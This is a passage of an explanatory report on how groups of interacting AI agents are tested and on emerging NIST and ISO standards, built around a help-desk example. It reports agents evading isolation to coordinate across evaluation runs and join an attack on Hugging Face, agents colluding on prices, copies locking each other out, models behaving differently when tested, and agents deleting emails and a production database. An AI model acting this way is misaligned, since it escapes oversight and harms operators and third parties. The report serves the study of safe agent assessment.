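In 2026, Reid and colleagues added a causal model that helps an assessor decide what to test. In this model, one or more risk factors, such as agents built on the same AI model, lead to a failure mode through some mechanism, and the failure mode leads to harm. A risk factor can be present even in a system that works well. Prevention controls act before the failure, while recovery controls detect it and limit the damage. Assurance activities check that both kinds of control work. All of this depends on foundations such as logs and a separate identity for each agent.

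The help desk's agents can delegate work to each other, which is one risk factor. Suppose a contractor asks for access to the payroll system. The diagnosis agent can't grant it, so it passes the request to the account agent, which has that authority. The account agent treats the request as already approved and grants access. Security engineers call this failure a "confused deputy". To prevent it, the company can have the software check the contractor's entitlement when access is granted. For recovery, it can send the payroll manager an alert with an option to cancel the access. For assurance, it can test the system with a request that ought to fail.

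If the entitlement check blocks that request, the testers learn nothing about the alert. They should therefore turn off the check in the sandbox, let the grant go through and see how quickly the payroll manager can cancel it. They can also test shutdown by stopping an agent halfway through a task and checking whether any helper agents it started also stop.

Reid and colleagues propose testing human reviewers, who are also a control, with deliberate errors. For example, a technician might catch 19 of 20 bad requests when there is plenty of time but only 11 of 20 on a busy day. A pilot run only in quiet periods would therefore make the company too confident in human approval. The company could cap the number of reviews per hour and slow the agents down when requests exceed that limit.

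### When someone else runs one of the agents

Suppose the help desk also orders replacement laptops from a supplier, whose own agent quotes prices and delivery dates. The two companies could link test versions of their agents and give them invented orders. They would have to agree on which scenarios and versions to test and which logs to share, since neither company could trace a failure across the link from its own records alone.

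If the supplier refuses, research that simulates dealings between organisations offers some guidance on building a stand-in. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) simulated a supply chain of small businesses run by agents. Many went bankrupt, and financial pressure changed which tools the agents chose, often for the worse. The laptop company's stand-ins should therefore include a supplier in financial trouble, since a test with only healthy suppliers could miss this behaviour. Tests are also easier to repeat with a simulated supplier than with a real one, as Hollbeck and colleagues did in December 2026 when they reran their experiments with 16 newer models.

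Results can also depend heavily on how the testers set up the market. Anthropic placed three to eight agents with identical costs in a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' simulated markets, no model colluded unless its prompt encouraged it. The two experiments used different models and rules, so it is hard to tell why their results differed. A company that tests its agent in only one kind of market could easily draw the wrong conclusion about it.

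For an open environment, the company can test how its own agent copes with dishonest strangers. In one such test, Anthropic had an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four sources. One source lied at a fixed rate, and the agent was not warned. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Anthropic compared each model with two simple rules, one that trusted every source and one that ignored the liar once contradictions had exposed it. At higher lying rates, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

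The test had only one liar, but on the open internet several agents might support the same false story. For the help desk, the company could vary the number of outside agents and the share that tell the same lie. In every case, the account agent should never change someone's access at the request of a stranger's agent.

### How developers assess large groups of agents

AI developers run much larger groups of agents than most companies do. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave 1,000 agents 60 mathematical statements to prove, ending with Fermat's Last Theorem. One agent led the other 999, and the team finished in 28.7 hours. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without internet access and reached the model, a shared code repository and a shared database through a gateway. A classifier checked every command and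 file edit before it took effect, and an offline monitor reviewed the team's actions.

The proof is strong evidence that the team completed its task, because the programming language Lean checks every step. A help desk has no equivalent way to confirm that it solved an employee's problem. The reason for the team's efficiency is less clear. The team used a third as many output tokens as the agents in Anthropic's earlier project, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, which took a little under two weeks. But the team also had a newer model, different tools and 47 results that the earlier agents had already proved, and the comparison can't show how much each of these helped.

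The experiment also revealed a problem of scale that an assessor testing only ten agents would probably have missed. When all the agents shared one machine, it reached its limits at about 100 agents. Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of the 100-agent runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

Anthropic's smaller experiments test more directly how agents treat each other. In one, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, and each deciding fact was known to only one agent. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so in about 85% of 400 trials, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models' groups. Those other groups did worse than chance because discussion tended to reinforce what everyone already knew.

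In another experiment, three copies of the same model received conflicting instructions to rewrite one program in different languages. None knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the copies began by interfering with each other's work. Across 120 four-hour runs per model, 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, while most of the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 runs ended by force or remained unsettled. In some of the Mythos 5 runs, one agent had locked the others out before agreeing to a truce, so the final outcomes alone make the agents' behaviour look better than it was.

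The most detailed public account for OpenAI comes from an investigation after an incident. In July 2026, about 1,200 of its agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and used about $400,000 in free computing credits. OpenAI provided a fuller set of transcripts only after the investigators pointed out gaps in their second report, so their conclusions depended a good deal on the company's cooperation.

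The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has reported a similar problem. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other evaluation runs. In both cases, agents that the testers meant to keep separate formed a multi-agent system. A failure rate from 1,500 runs is also much less informative if the runs can influence each other.

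Finding such cases afterwards can require a very large search. When Anthropic looked for evaluations that had reached the internet, its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that contained a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, including subagent logs. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This search was for internet access, but an assessor could use the same two steps to look for coordination failures.

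Google DeepMind has committed $10 million to studying what happens when agents interact at scale, according to the newsletter *Claude Corps arrives*.

### Where the sources agree

Gradient and Anthropic both favour testing the group of agents directly, and both start in closed environments. Gradient's method then increases the system's exposure in steps, while the 1,000-agent team stayed in its sandboxes throughout.

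They also agree on using several kinds of evidence and protection. Reid and colleagues want simulations, logs, baselines and red teaming to support the same conclusion before a company relies on it. Martin argues that no single layer of defence can contain a team of agents, so the experiment combined sandboxes with two kinds of monitoring.

All of this work depends on good records. Gradient's 2026 report treats logs as a foundation for other controls, and METR and Anthropic both had to go back for transcripts that their first searches had not covered. An organisation therefore needs to decide before the first test which messages, actions and changes to shared memory it will record, and to link each one to a particular agent.

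## Why have these methods not become standards?

The staged method works for an organisation willing to rely on its own judgement at many points, but a standard would have to lead assessors working independently to similar answers. Reid and colleagues, who developed most of the method, called for such standards in 2026 because existing tests use simplified simulations that differ widely from what happens in deployment.

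Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) summarised the evidence on advanced AI in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with guidance from more than 100 experts. They found that systematic evaluations of agents' reliability were limited and lacked standardisation. This finding covers agents in general, so a standard for groups of agents has no settled single-agent standard to build on. They also warned that errors could spread or be correlated among interacting agents, but found limited evidence from deployed systems. They considered it unclear whether research on older kinds of multi-agent system applies to agents built on language models.

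That report came out in February 2026, five months before about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate during tests. Incidents like that one prove that groups of agents can fail outside planned experiments, but they don't show how often this happens. A standards committee would want to know that before setting a limit.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes ten principles for managing the risks of agents, and "multi-agent stability" is among the newest. Principles from ordinary security engineering, such as giving an agent only the permissions it needs, have more tools that work across companies, while multi-agent security is still largely a research subject. Government AI institutes have run three joint exercises to develop common testing practices. The third was on agents, and UK AISI described agent testing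 as nascent in its account of the exercise.

### Obstacles to a repeatable test

An assessor first has to decide what belongs to the system. The help desk has intake, diagnosis and account agents, but on a busy morning the diagnosis agent might start two helper agents, and an agent in the payroll department might begin reading the shared ticket history. One assessor could count three agents and another six. Reid and colleagues note that a test also has to reproduce how the agents' actions affect their shared environment.

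Casper and Mindermann would widen the test further, to cover separate deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure. This is sensible, because one faulty tool could break two systems at once. But two systems with no direct link could then belong in the same test, so a standard would need a rule for which systems to include.

Agents also adapt to each other, so the length of a test matters. Suppose a tester runs the help desk for one day, wipes the agents' notes and repeats this 300 times. The tester gets 300 separate results, but misses failures that take longer than a day to develop. If the agents instead keep their notes for 300 days, the account agent might stop checking requests from a diagnosis agent that has always been right. But those 300 days form one connected history, and a second history could turn out differently, so statistically they are closer to one result than to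 300. A few runs of this length are not enough to measure how often rare failures happen.

Publishing a test procedure as a standard could make it less useful, because developers could train agents on its scenarios, either deliberately or because copies end up in the training data. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not continue afterwards.

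For systems that cross company boundaries, the procedure would also have to specify the counterparty agents. A standards body could write a set of reference agents for this. For example, every procurement agent could face the same ten simulated suppliers, some of them dishonest, so that buyers could compare results. But Reid and colleagues point out that collusion and deceptive bargaining arise only when agents pursue goals that really diverge, and that one company can't accurately simulate another's agents. They want permanent test arenas where several organisations enter their own agents and share the results. Researchers are still working out how to run them.

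The procedure would probably rely on an AI judge to read the results, and the judge may share blind spots with the agents. Reid and colleagues add that a judge may be sycophantic towards the system it grades, and that agents trained on its scores may learn to exploit its weaknesses.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 conversations contain a failure and the standard allows a failure rate of 3%. A judge that misses 10% of failures finds 45 and reports a rate of 4.5%, so the system fails the standard. A judge built on the same model as the agents might miss 60%, find 20 and report 2%, so the system passes. The standard could name one approved judge to make results consistent, but they could still be wrong. The vendor might also withdraw the judge's model within a year or two.

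### What a thorough test would cost

Reid and colleagues warn that the computation required can become prohibitive, because the number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents. The links between agents illustrate this growth. There are n(n − 1)/2 possible links among n agents, so five agents have 10 and 20 agents have 190. Each link can be present or absent, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to connect five agents and 2¹⁹⁰, a number with 58 digits, to connect 20.

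The rarer a failure has to be, the more runs a tester needs. The calculation for the help desk's 1,500 clean tickets also works here. After 300 independent runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs, because the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

The table combines the two calculations. It assumes that the tester checks each link separately and never sees a failure.

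| Agents | Possible links | Runs for a 1% bound on each link | Runs for a 0.1% bound on each link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 20 | 190 | 57,000 | 570,000 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 1,485,000 | 14,850,000 |

At an assumed $2 per run, the 20-agent system would cost $114,000 to test at the looser limit and $1.14 million at the stricter one. If the company then replaced one agent, retesting that agent's 19 links at the looser limit would take 5,700 runs and cost $11,400. If all 20 agents used the same model and the vendor updated it, the company would have to repeat all the tests.

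A company that only wants the overall failure rate for a known mix of tasks doesn't need to test every link between agents. It can run the whole system 300 times, however many agents there are. But those runs might use a particular link only three times, so the company would learn little about what happens if that link becomes busy. Even testing every link would miss failures that occur only when three agents interact. Twenty agents form 1,140 different groups of three, so in practice testers have to choose which combinations to try.

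### Why results expire

Neither bound holds once deployment conditions differ from those in the test. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of others. Six months later, dozens of agents may be competing for scarce slots, with new strategies and less time to respond.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the agent fails on 20% of requests when several agents want the same slot, and on 0.1% of other requests. If 1% of requests are contested during testing, the overall failure rate is 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.3%, and the tester's 1% bound is correct. If a fifth of requests are contested six months later, the rate rises to 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 0.1%, or about 4.1%, even though the agent hasn't changed. Running the original test 3,000 times instead of 300 would not have revealed this increase, because it would only have estimated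 the 0.3% rate more precisely.

Deploying agents can cause this change. If many companies' booking agents pass the test and enter the marketplace, they create the crowding that the test left out. Reid and colleagues recommend recalibrating tests to current conditions and also comparing an agent with its own earlier behaviour. The comparison takes less work, but it would have missed the change here, because the agent still handles each kind of request as it did before. A standard with a fixed set of scenarios would also miss it, and committees take years to revise standards.

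### Missing incident data

Few good records of past failures exist to help testers choose combinations and keep scenarios up to date. According to Reid and colleagues, the main collections, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, record harms only after they become public. Companies tend to keep other failures private to protect their reputations.

The best-known cases are dramatic. An OpenClaw agent deleted the emails of Meta's alignment director, and a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live production database. Reid and colleagues say that the field lacks a collection of the subtler failures that companies regularly find in their own deployments. At a help desk, for example, this might be a garbled handoff that a technician fixed in two minutes. Records of such failures could show testers which handoffs cause trouble. To estimate a failure rate,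 testers would also need to know how many handoffs went well, which incident databases don't normally record.

In May 2026, more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on managing AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists areas for future work, including evidence collection, information sharing, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, who may each hold only part of the record. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.) A committee also needs incident data to write a good standard, but companies need a standard format before their data can be combined.

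### Agreement and money

Even with better data, a standard would take time to agree on. ISO standards usually take about three years from proposal to publication, because national bodies comment and vote on successive drafts. Bengio and colleagues write that legislation also takes years, while the best AI systems improve from month to month. In February 2026 they reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Later that year, Anthropic had a team of 1,000 agents work on mathematical proofs for more than a day. A committee that started in February could have found its assumptions out of date before it finished a first draft.

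Competing vendors also have to agree. Reid and colleagues expect customers' agents to have trouble using a shared environment if Microsoft, Amazon and Google adopt different standards for agents or implement the same one differently. Agent identification systems are especially prone to vendor lock-in, and no institution has clearly taken responsibility for connecting them. A laboratory testing two vendors' agents together would face the same difficulty, because it would need to combine their logs.

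Developers have mixed incentives. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer who delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. A developer might therefore accept a testing standard that binds everyone but hesitate to be the first to follow a voluntary one. Developers also know about safety problems that they don't disclose, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as protecting intellectual property. Standards bodies still depend on developers, and NIST has made industry-led standards development one of the three parts of its AI Agent Standards Initiative.

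Shared infrastructure is also hard to fund because nobody wants to pay for it alone. Suppose a test arena costs $10 million a year and saves each of 100 companies $500,000. The total saving is five times the cost, but no single company would save enough to justify building it, and each would prefer the others to pay. The arena would also benefit outsiders, such as buyers who avoid a collusive price, but companies have little reason to count those benefits when deciding how much to contribute, which makes the funding shortfall worse.

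Without reliable identities for agents, an assessor can't tell which agent produced each entry in a shared log. An agent platform can issue identities to its own agents, but it has no commercial reason to issue them to agents it doesn't control. Reid and colleagues compare the missing identity system with Let's Encrypt, a service that made encrypted connections nearly universal by giving websites free digital certificates. They suggest that a standards body with government funding may be best placed to organise the work, but none has taken it on.

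It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered an emergency stop across several platforms, halting other companies' agents and costing them business. The idea of such a stop is familiar, since stock exchanges already halt trading when prices move too fast.

### The dispute over timing

Some of these obstacles may shrink as research continues, which is a reason to wait. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma" but don't recommend a policy. They warn that acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can expose society to serious harm.

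Responses to a US consultation give some idea of where companies stand. In January 2026, NIST asked how to measure and improve the security of agents (*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, 2026). Wallsten and Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, counted more than 80 substantive replies. The request was about security, so the replies are only indirect evidence of views on multi-agent risk assessment as a whole.

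CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, asked the federal government to "allow flexibility for different safety approaches". This is a mild argument for caution, and the association's members have a commercial interest in flexibility. Reid and colleagues (2025) offered their methods as "a toolkit, not a prescription" because the field was too immature for a fixed procedure.

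Test results better support the cautious side. Singapore AISI and its Korean counterpart tested agents on 12 realistic tasks in areas such as office work and customer service, and found that an agent could complete its task and still mishandle data. Task completion is easy to measure, so an early standard might well have relied on it, and assessors would then have certified agents that leak private information.

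Some regulations use thresholds for the computing power used to train a model to decide which risk-management requirements apply. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now also improve a model's results by using more computing power when it runs. A capable system could therefore fall below the threshold, and thresholds set in law are slow to change.

Reid and colleagues warned in 2026 that the longer the gaps stay open, "the more deployment conventions will harden in their absence". They argue that identity systems, emergency stops and monitoring across many organisations are cheaper to build now than after large numbers of agents are in use, when some may be impossible to add.

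Several AI developers also want public bodies to act soon. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from an industry group of leading developers, cites the field's immaturity and the difficulty of evaluating agents as reasons for rigorous guidance. Anthropic (2026) called NIST's request well-timed and its questions urgent. Neither organization demanded a binding standard in these statements, and guidance is easier to revise than a binding standard if it turns out to be wrong.

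In NIST's official summary, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement that security concerns were holding back the adoption of agents. Respondents saw a role for government in providing guidance, helping organisations share information and promoting standards. The disagreement is therefore more about how much standards should specify now than about whether they are useful.

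Approval prompts show that both sides have a point. Many agent products ask the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. In their replies to NIST, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity warned of approval fatigue, in which users get used to the prompts and stop checking them. Microsoft argued that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person. Casper and Mindermann, who compare these replies, conclude that approving each action is already showing strain. An early standard might have required this seemingly obvious safeguard for every action, making a weak control compulsory, but companies adopted it widely even without a standard.

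### Provisional and process standards

A standards body could publish a provisional document, such as the technical specifications ISO issues for subjects that are still developing. ISO normally reviews these after three years, which is sooner than full standards but still too slow for the booking agent, whose test went out of date in six months. The specification could keep the general procedure in its main text and put the scenarios in a separate list that a small group updates every few months. However, customers and insurers might write the provisional limits into contracts and treat them as settled.

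A process standard would avoid setting a common limit. It could require an organisation to:

- list the agents, tools and shared data in the system
- choose an acceptable failure rate before testing
- report the number of runs and how much the results varied
- check the AI judge against human readers
- test again when an agent, a model or a counterparty changes.

A company that governs all its agents could take all these steps now. The steps should apply to complete tasks as well as individual controls. OpenAI argued in its reply to NIST, which Casper and Mindermann quote, that an incident may result "from the specific order and combination of tool calls" even when no single safeguard has failed.

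An organisation could follow every step of a process standard and still run a poor test. The help desk could use only neatly typed tickets, choose a generous limit and receive a certificate. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well AI risk-management practices work in the real world, so it would be unwise to assume that following a process makes a system safe. Requiring companies to publish their scenarios and limits would let customers see how easy the test was, but companies would probably resist publishing details that help attackers or make it easier to train agents on the test.

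Common formats for logs, agent identities and incident reports are a safer place to start, because they would be useful whichever tests prove best. In aviation, pilots can report near misses in confidence to a system run by NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. A similar system for agents could collect the small failures that public databases miss, but it would need funding.

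Each side of the dispute is therefore right about a different part of a standard. Formats and identity systems become harder to change as more agents depend on them, so delay makes a later standard harder to adopt. A mistake in a log format is also fairly easy to correct, since software can convert old records. A bad pass mark is more dangerous, because companies may deploy unsafe systems that meet it. Standards bodies have good reason to wait to set pass marks until researchers can compare test scores with failure rates in real deployments. Researchers need incident data to do this, which companies now keep private.

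## What are the official standards bodies working on?

Most of the official work concerns things an assessor would use, such as security controls, identities for agents and common terms for incidents. The project closest to a multi-agent standard is at NIST, which proposed in August 2025 to select security controls for multi-agent systems. The project's page still had no draft of that selection when NIST last updated it on 20 October 2026. The international and European bodies have standards for managing AI risk in general, but apparently none for evaluating multi-agent systems.

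### NIST's agent initiative

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. The centre became CAISSI after an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence". NIST did not update its older documents, so the same project can appear under two names.

Private bodies write most American standards, and NIST contributes research, meetings and advice. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which is not a drafting committee, divides its work into three "pillars". Under the first, NIST looks for gaps in existing standards, writes voluntary guidelines that industry committees can draw on, and takes part in international standards bodies. The second supports open protocols for agents, and the National Science Foundation pays for some of the work on their security. The third is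 research on agent identity and on security evaluations.

NIST explicitly mentions interacting agents only in the third pillar, where it studies identity and authentication so that agents can deal securely with people and with each other. That pillar's security evaluations could eventually supply a repeatable test procedure. But they would test whether agents resist an attacker, and no attacker was involved when the travel chatbot and its booking agent bought the wrong ticket.

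The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expected the initiative to extend to testing and assurance methods and to interaction among agents from several vendors, but NIST's own description is narrower. More usefully for a regulated company, the firm noted that nothing in the initiative is binding, but that NIST's frameworks often influence what supervisors expect and what large customers write into contracts. NIST also planned listening sessions for April 2026 with the finance, health care and education sectors on what keeps them from adopting AI.

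ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) reported that research, guidelines and other products were expected within months of the launch. Several have since appeared, on identity, incidents and attacks, but none is a method for assessing connected agents.

### The multi-agent overlay

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls that US federal agencies must use and many companies follow by choice. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system by selecting the relevant controls, adjusting their wording and adding advice. NIST is preparing a set of AI overlays called COSIS, which was named COSAiS until October 2026. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed use cases, including one for single-agent systems and one for multi-agent systems.

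The project is behind schedule. After publishing a concept paper in August 2025, NIST aimed to release the first overlay as a public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began that October. In January 2026 NIST published an outline of the overlay for predictive AI (systems that forecast machine failures or screen job applicants, for example) and moved the target for the first two volumes to the fiscal year's third quarter, which ended in June. The outline put single-agent and multi-agent systems in one volume, NISTIR 8605D, the last of five. NIST intended to finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources".

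On 20 October, after the fiscal year had ended, the predictive AI outline was still the only overlay text on NIST's project page, and the multi-agent overlay was still a proposed use case. Companies that run agents have no reliable publication date for the multi-agent overlay to plan around, because the volumes ahead of it are late and funding for the series is uncertain.

The January outline gives a good idea of the format. It lists about 60 controls that might go into the predictive AI overlay, including event logging, penetration testing, separate test environments and fail-safe procedures. Each entry is meant to state whether the control is already in NIST's standard set for moderate-risk systems, when in the system's life it applies, and which known attack it addresses. The entry on "least privilege" advises organisations to work out the minimum access rights that each user, service,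 model and data pipeline needs.

A multi-agent version of that entry could be useful to the help desk. It might specify that the diagnosis agent can read the staff directory but not change it, and that passing a request from one agent to another doesn't approve it. These rules would deal with the "confused deputy" failure that let a contractor into the payroll system.

However, the overlay would probably leave out a good deal. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* defines a multi-agent system as agents "working in concert", which describes the help desk but not a procurement agent bargaining with its suppliers' agents. Conflict and collusion between organisations would therefore be outside the overlay unless NIST widens the definition.

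The overlays are also meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, the usual aims of computer security. They offer little help with reliability failures beyond better logs for tracing them. The booking agent could buy the wrong ticket, or the forecasting agent could misread a chart, even with every control on the list working.

The overlay could bring a developed system of checking. SP 800-53A, a companion to the catalogue, describes how assessors should examine documents, interview staff and test mechanisms for each control. The moderate-risk set of controls that NIST assumes an organisation has already adopted also calls for independent assessors. An overlay built on these would come close to meeting two of the five tests of maturity, the repeatable procedure and the independent assessors, but only for checking whether the controls are in place and working.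 It would not show how often the company's agents may fail as a group. NIST also says that organisations don't have to use the overlays.

### Identities for agents

NIST's work on identity has drawn the most comment. In February 2026 its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example solutions with industry, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper received more than 600 formal responses. NIST's request for views on agent security a month earlier drew far fewer.

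The work is still at an early stage. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* describes a "potential" project and invites comments on whether a demonstration would be the best way to tackle the problem. The centre has released a summary of the comments and will publish further material gradually, without a fixed comment period.

Two blog posts have come out of it so far. The first, NIST's *Back to the Future* from August 2026, describes how people set up agents now. Many people give an agent their own password. If the help desk's account agent logs in as a technician, the records show that the technician reset a password, and an assessor can't tell whether the technician or the agent did it. Others give the agent a permanent key, which works for anyone who gets hold of it.

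NIST thinks established standards already solve much of this. OAuth 2.0 lets a person grant a program limited access without handing over a password, and SPIFFE gives each piece of running software its own identity. Newer specifications deal with delegation, the difficult part of multi-agent systems. One of them, Transaction Tokens, is meant to carry the original authorisation down a chain of agents and narrow it at each step. At the help desk, the intake agent could receive a token for one employee's ticket. The diagnosis agent would then pass on a token good only for resetting that employee's password, so the account agent could not use it to open the payroll system, whatever instructions the message contained.

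Short-lived credentials would also have helped the company whose procurement agent kept using its old spending limit. If the agent had needed a new credential every hour, the lower limit would have taken effect within an hour.

Agents that belong to the public are harder to manage because a company has little control over their identity. If a customer has shared a password with an agent, the company may be unable to tell the two apart. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops passwordless login methods, is looking at credentials that tie an agent to its user, and that this work is at an early stage. Until credentials like these exist, a company may not know which governance tier its customer-service system falls into.

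The second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 27 October. Work outside NIST is at a similar stage. The OpenID Foundation (2026), whose members write widely used login standards, told NIST that the identity systems agents rely on are "still maturing" and that nobody has yet built control as detailed as people expect from them.

Good agent identities would make it easier for an assessor to draw the system's boundary, read shared logs and repeat tests. They would not stop an agent with valid credentials from ordering ten times too much material.

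### Incidents and attacks

In October 2026 CAISSI and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and test agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for organisations that let highly capable agents work on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say it may also suit companies that deploy them. Its definition of an agent system covers several sub-agents and the software that coordinates them, so the practices also apply to groups of agents.

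One practice deals directly with interaction between agents. Developers should, where possible, run agents on single-use computers and limit communication between them to the intended channels, so that they can't coordinate without permission, as some of OpenAI's agents had done in July. The advice is meant to prevent accidental multi-agent systems and does not cover how to assess those built on purpose.

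The definitions may be more useful than the practices. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as an incident in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. They also define a near miss as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. Shared definitions are a first step towards collecting the incident data that researchers lack.

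They still exclude a lot of what goes wrong between agents. Three cases from the help desk and the travel desk show where the line falls:

- The account agent grants a contractor access to payroll because it takes another agent's request as approved. Nobody instructed it to break the access policy, so this would probably count if the harm was significant.
- An outsider's agent tricks the account agent into granting the same access. Here an attacker directed the action, so it isn't a control incident, though it may well be a cybersecurity incident.
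- The booking agent buys a ticket from the wrong airport. No control has failed and no policy has been broken, so the event belongs in neither category.

A database of only control incidents would therefore include only the first of the three cases. The agencies also leave a severity scale to future work, and without one a count of incidents would mix trivial events with disasters. Separately, NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its general guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents, after a May workshop on AI incidents.

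*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft taxonomy of attacks, came out on 9 November 2026 and is open for public comment until 18 December. Its five authors are from NIST, Northeastern University, the company ElevenLabs and the UK AI Security Institute. It replaces a March 2025 edition and classifies attacks by the kind of system, the stage at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. NIST says the new edition focuses on attacks on agentic systems, which now have a separate index.

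This matters for the overlays because NIST builds them by matching each attack in the taxonomy to controls in the catalogue. The January outline used the 2025 edition of the taxonomy, but a multi-agent overlay would presumably start from the new one, so comments received before 18 December could affect both the taxonomy and the overlay. Testers could also use the index to check, for example, that a red team has tried every listed way of planting a false note in a shared ticket history.

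If one of the help desk's own agents writes the false note by mistake, the taxonomy doesn't cover it because there is no attacker. The account agent would be just as likely to act on the note.

### The White House Accord

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Both deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

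As reported, the first deadline concerns who will check the companies, the second concerns what their internal controls must include, and neither is specifically about interacting agents. The order is also awkward, because the auditors are due to be in place a month before the minimum standards they might audit against.

The January standards could still cover groups of agents. Leaving them out would be odd after the July incident at OpenAI, and the October practices already contain suitable wording on communication between agents and on working with outside auditors. If the standards included such wording, the Accord would give the largest developers something close to independent assessors, the fifth test of maturity. But those assessors would have no agreed procedure or pass mark for groups of agents.

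Most companies would see little direct benefit. The six signatories are big developers and suppliers, and an auditor who looks at a developer's internal controls won't examine how a customer has connected three of its agents. The company that runs the help desk is responsible for the handoff between the diagnosis agent and the account agent.

### What the ISO/IEC standards require

ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, write AI standards through a joint committee called SC 42. The committee's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), which sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its use of AI. A company can get certified as meeting the standard.

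A certified company that runs the help desk has to do roughly the following:

- set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks
- assess the risks by a process that can give "consistent, valid and comparable results" when somebody repeats it
- choose controls for those risks, and justify leaving out any on the standard's own list
- assess the possible consequences for individuals, groups and society
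- repeat the assessments at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes.

This is a sensible list, and it touches on four of the five tests, but the standard leaves the content of each to the company. The company decides what the management system covers, so one firm could include the laptop supplier's agent in its assessment and another could leave it out. The company also writes its own tests and sets its own limit. The standard requires valid results, but there is little evidence on whether any multi-agent test is valid, so an auditor would have trouble saying what satisfies that requirement.

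ISO/IEC 42001 does best on the fifth test. Certification bodies exist, and ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets out what their auditors need to know. Those auditors check that the company has a risk process and follows it, but they don't run 1,500 tickets through the agents. A certificate is therefore decent evidence that somebody in the company is responsible for the risk, but only weak evidence about what the connected agents will do.

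The other two standards are guidance and contain no requirements. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) adapts the general process of ISO 31000 to AI and lists sources of risk, including the complexity of the environment and the degree of automation. Both of these sources apply to agents that act on each other's outputs, but an assessor still has to work out how. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) explains how to assess an AI system's effects on people, including what to record about the intended use and foreseeable misuse, who may be affected, and when to revisit the result. It would prompt the company to think about the employee whose operation the booking agent revealed to a colleague, but it has no procedure for finding out how often such leaks happen.

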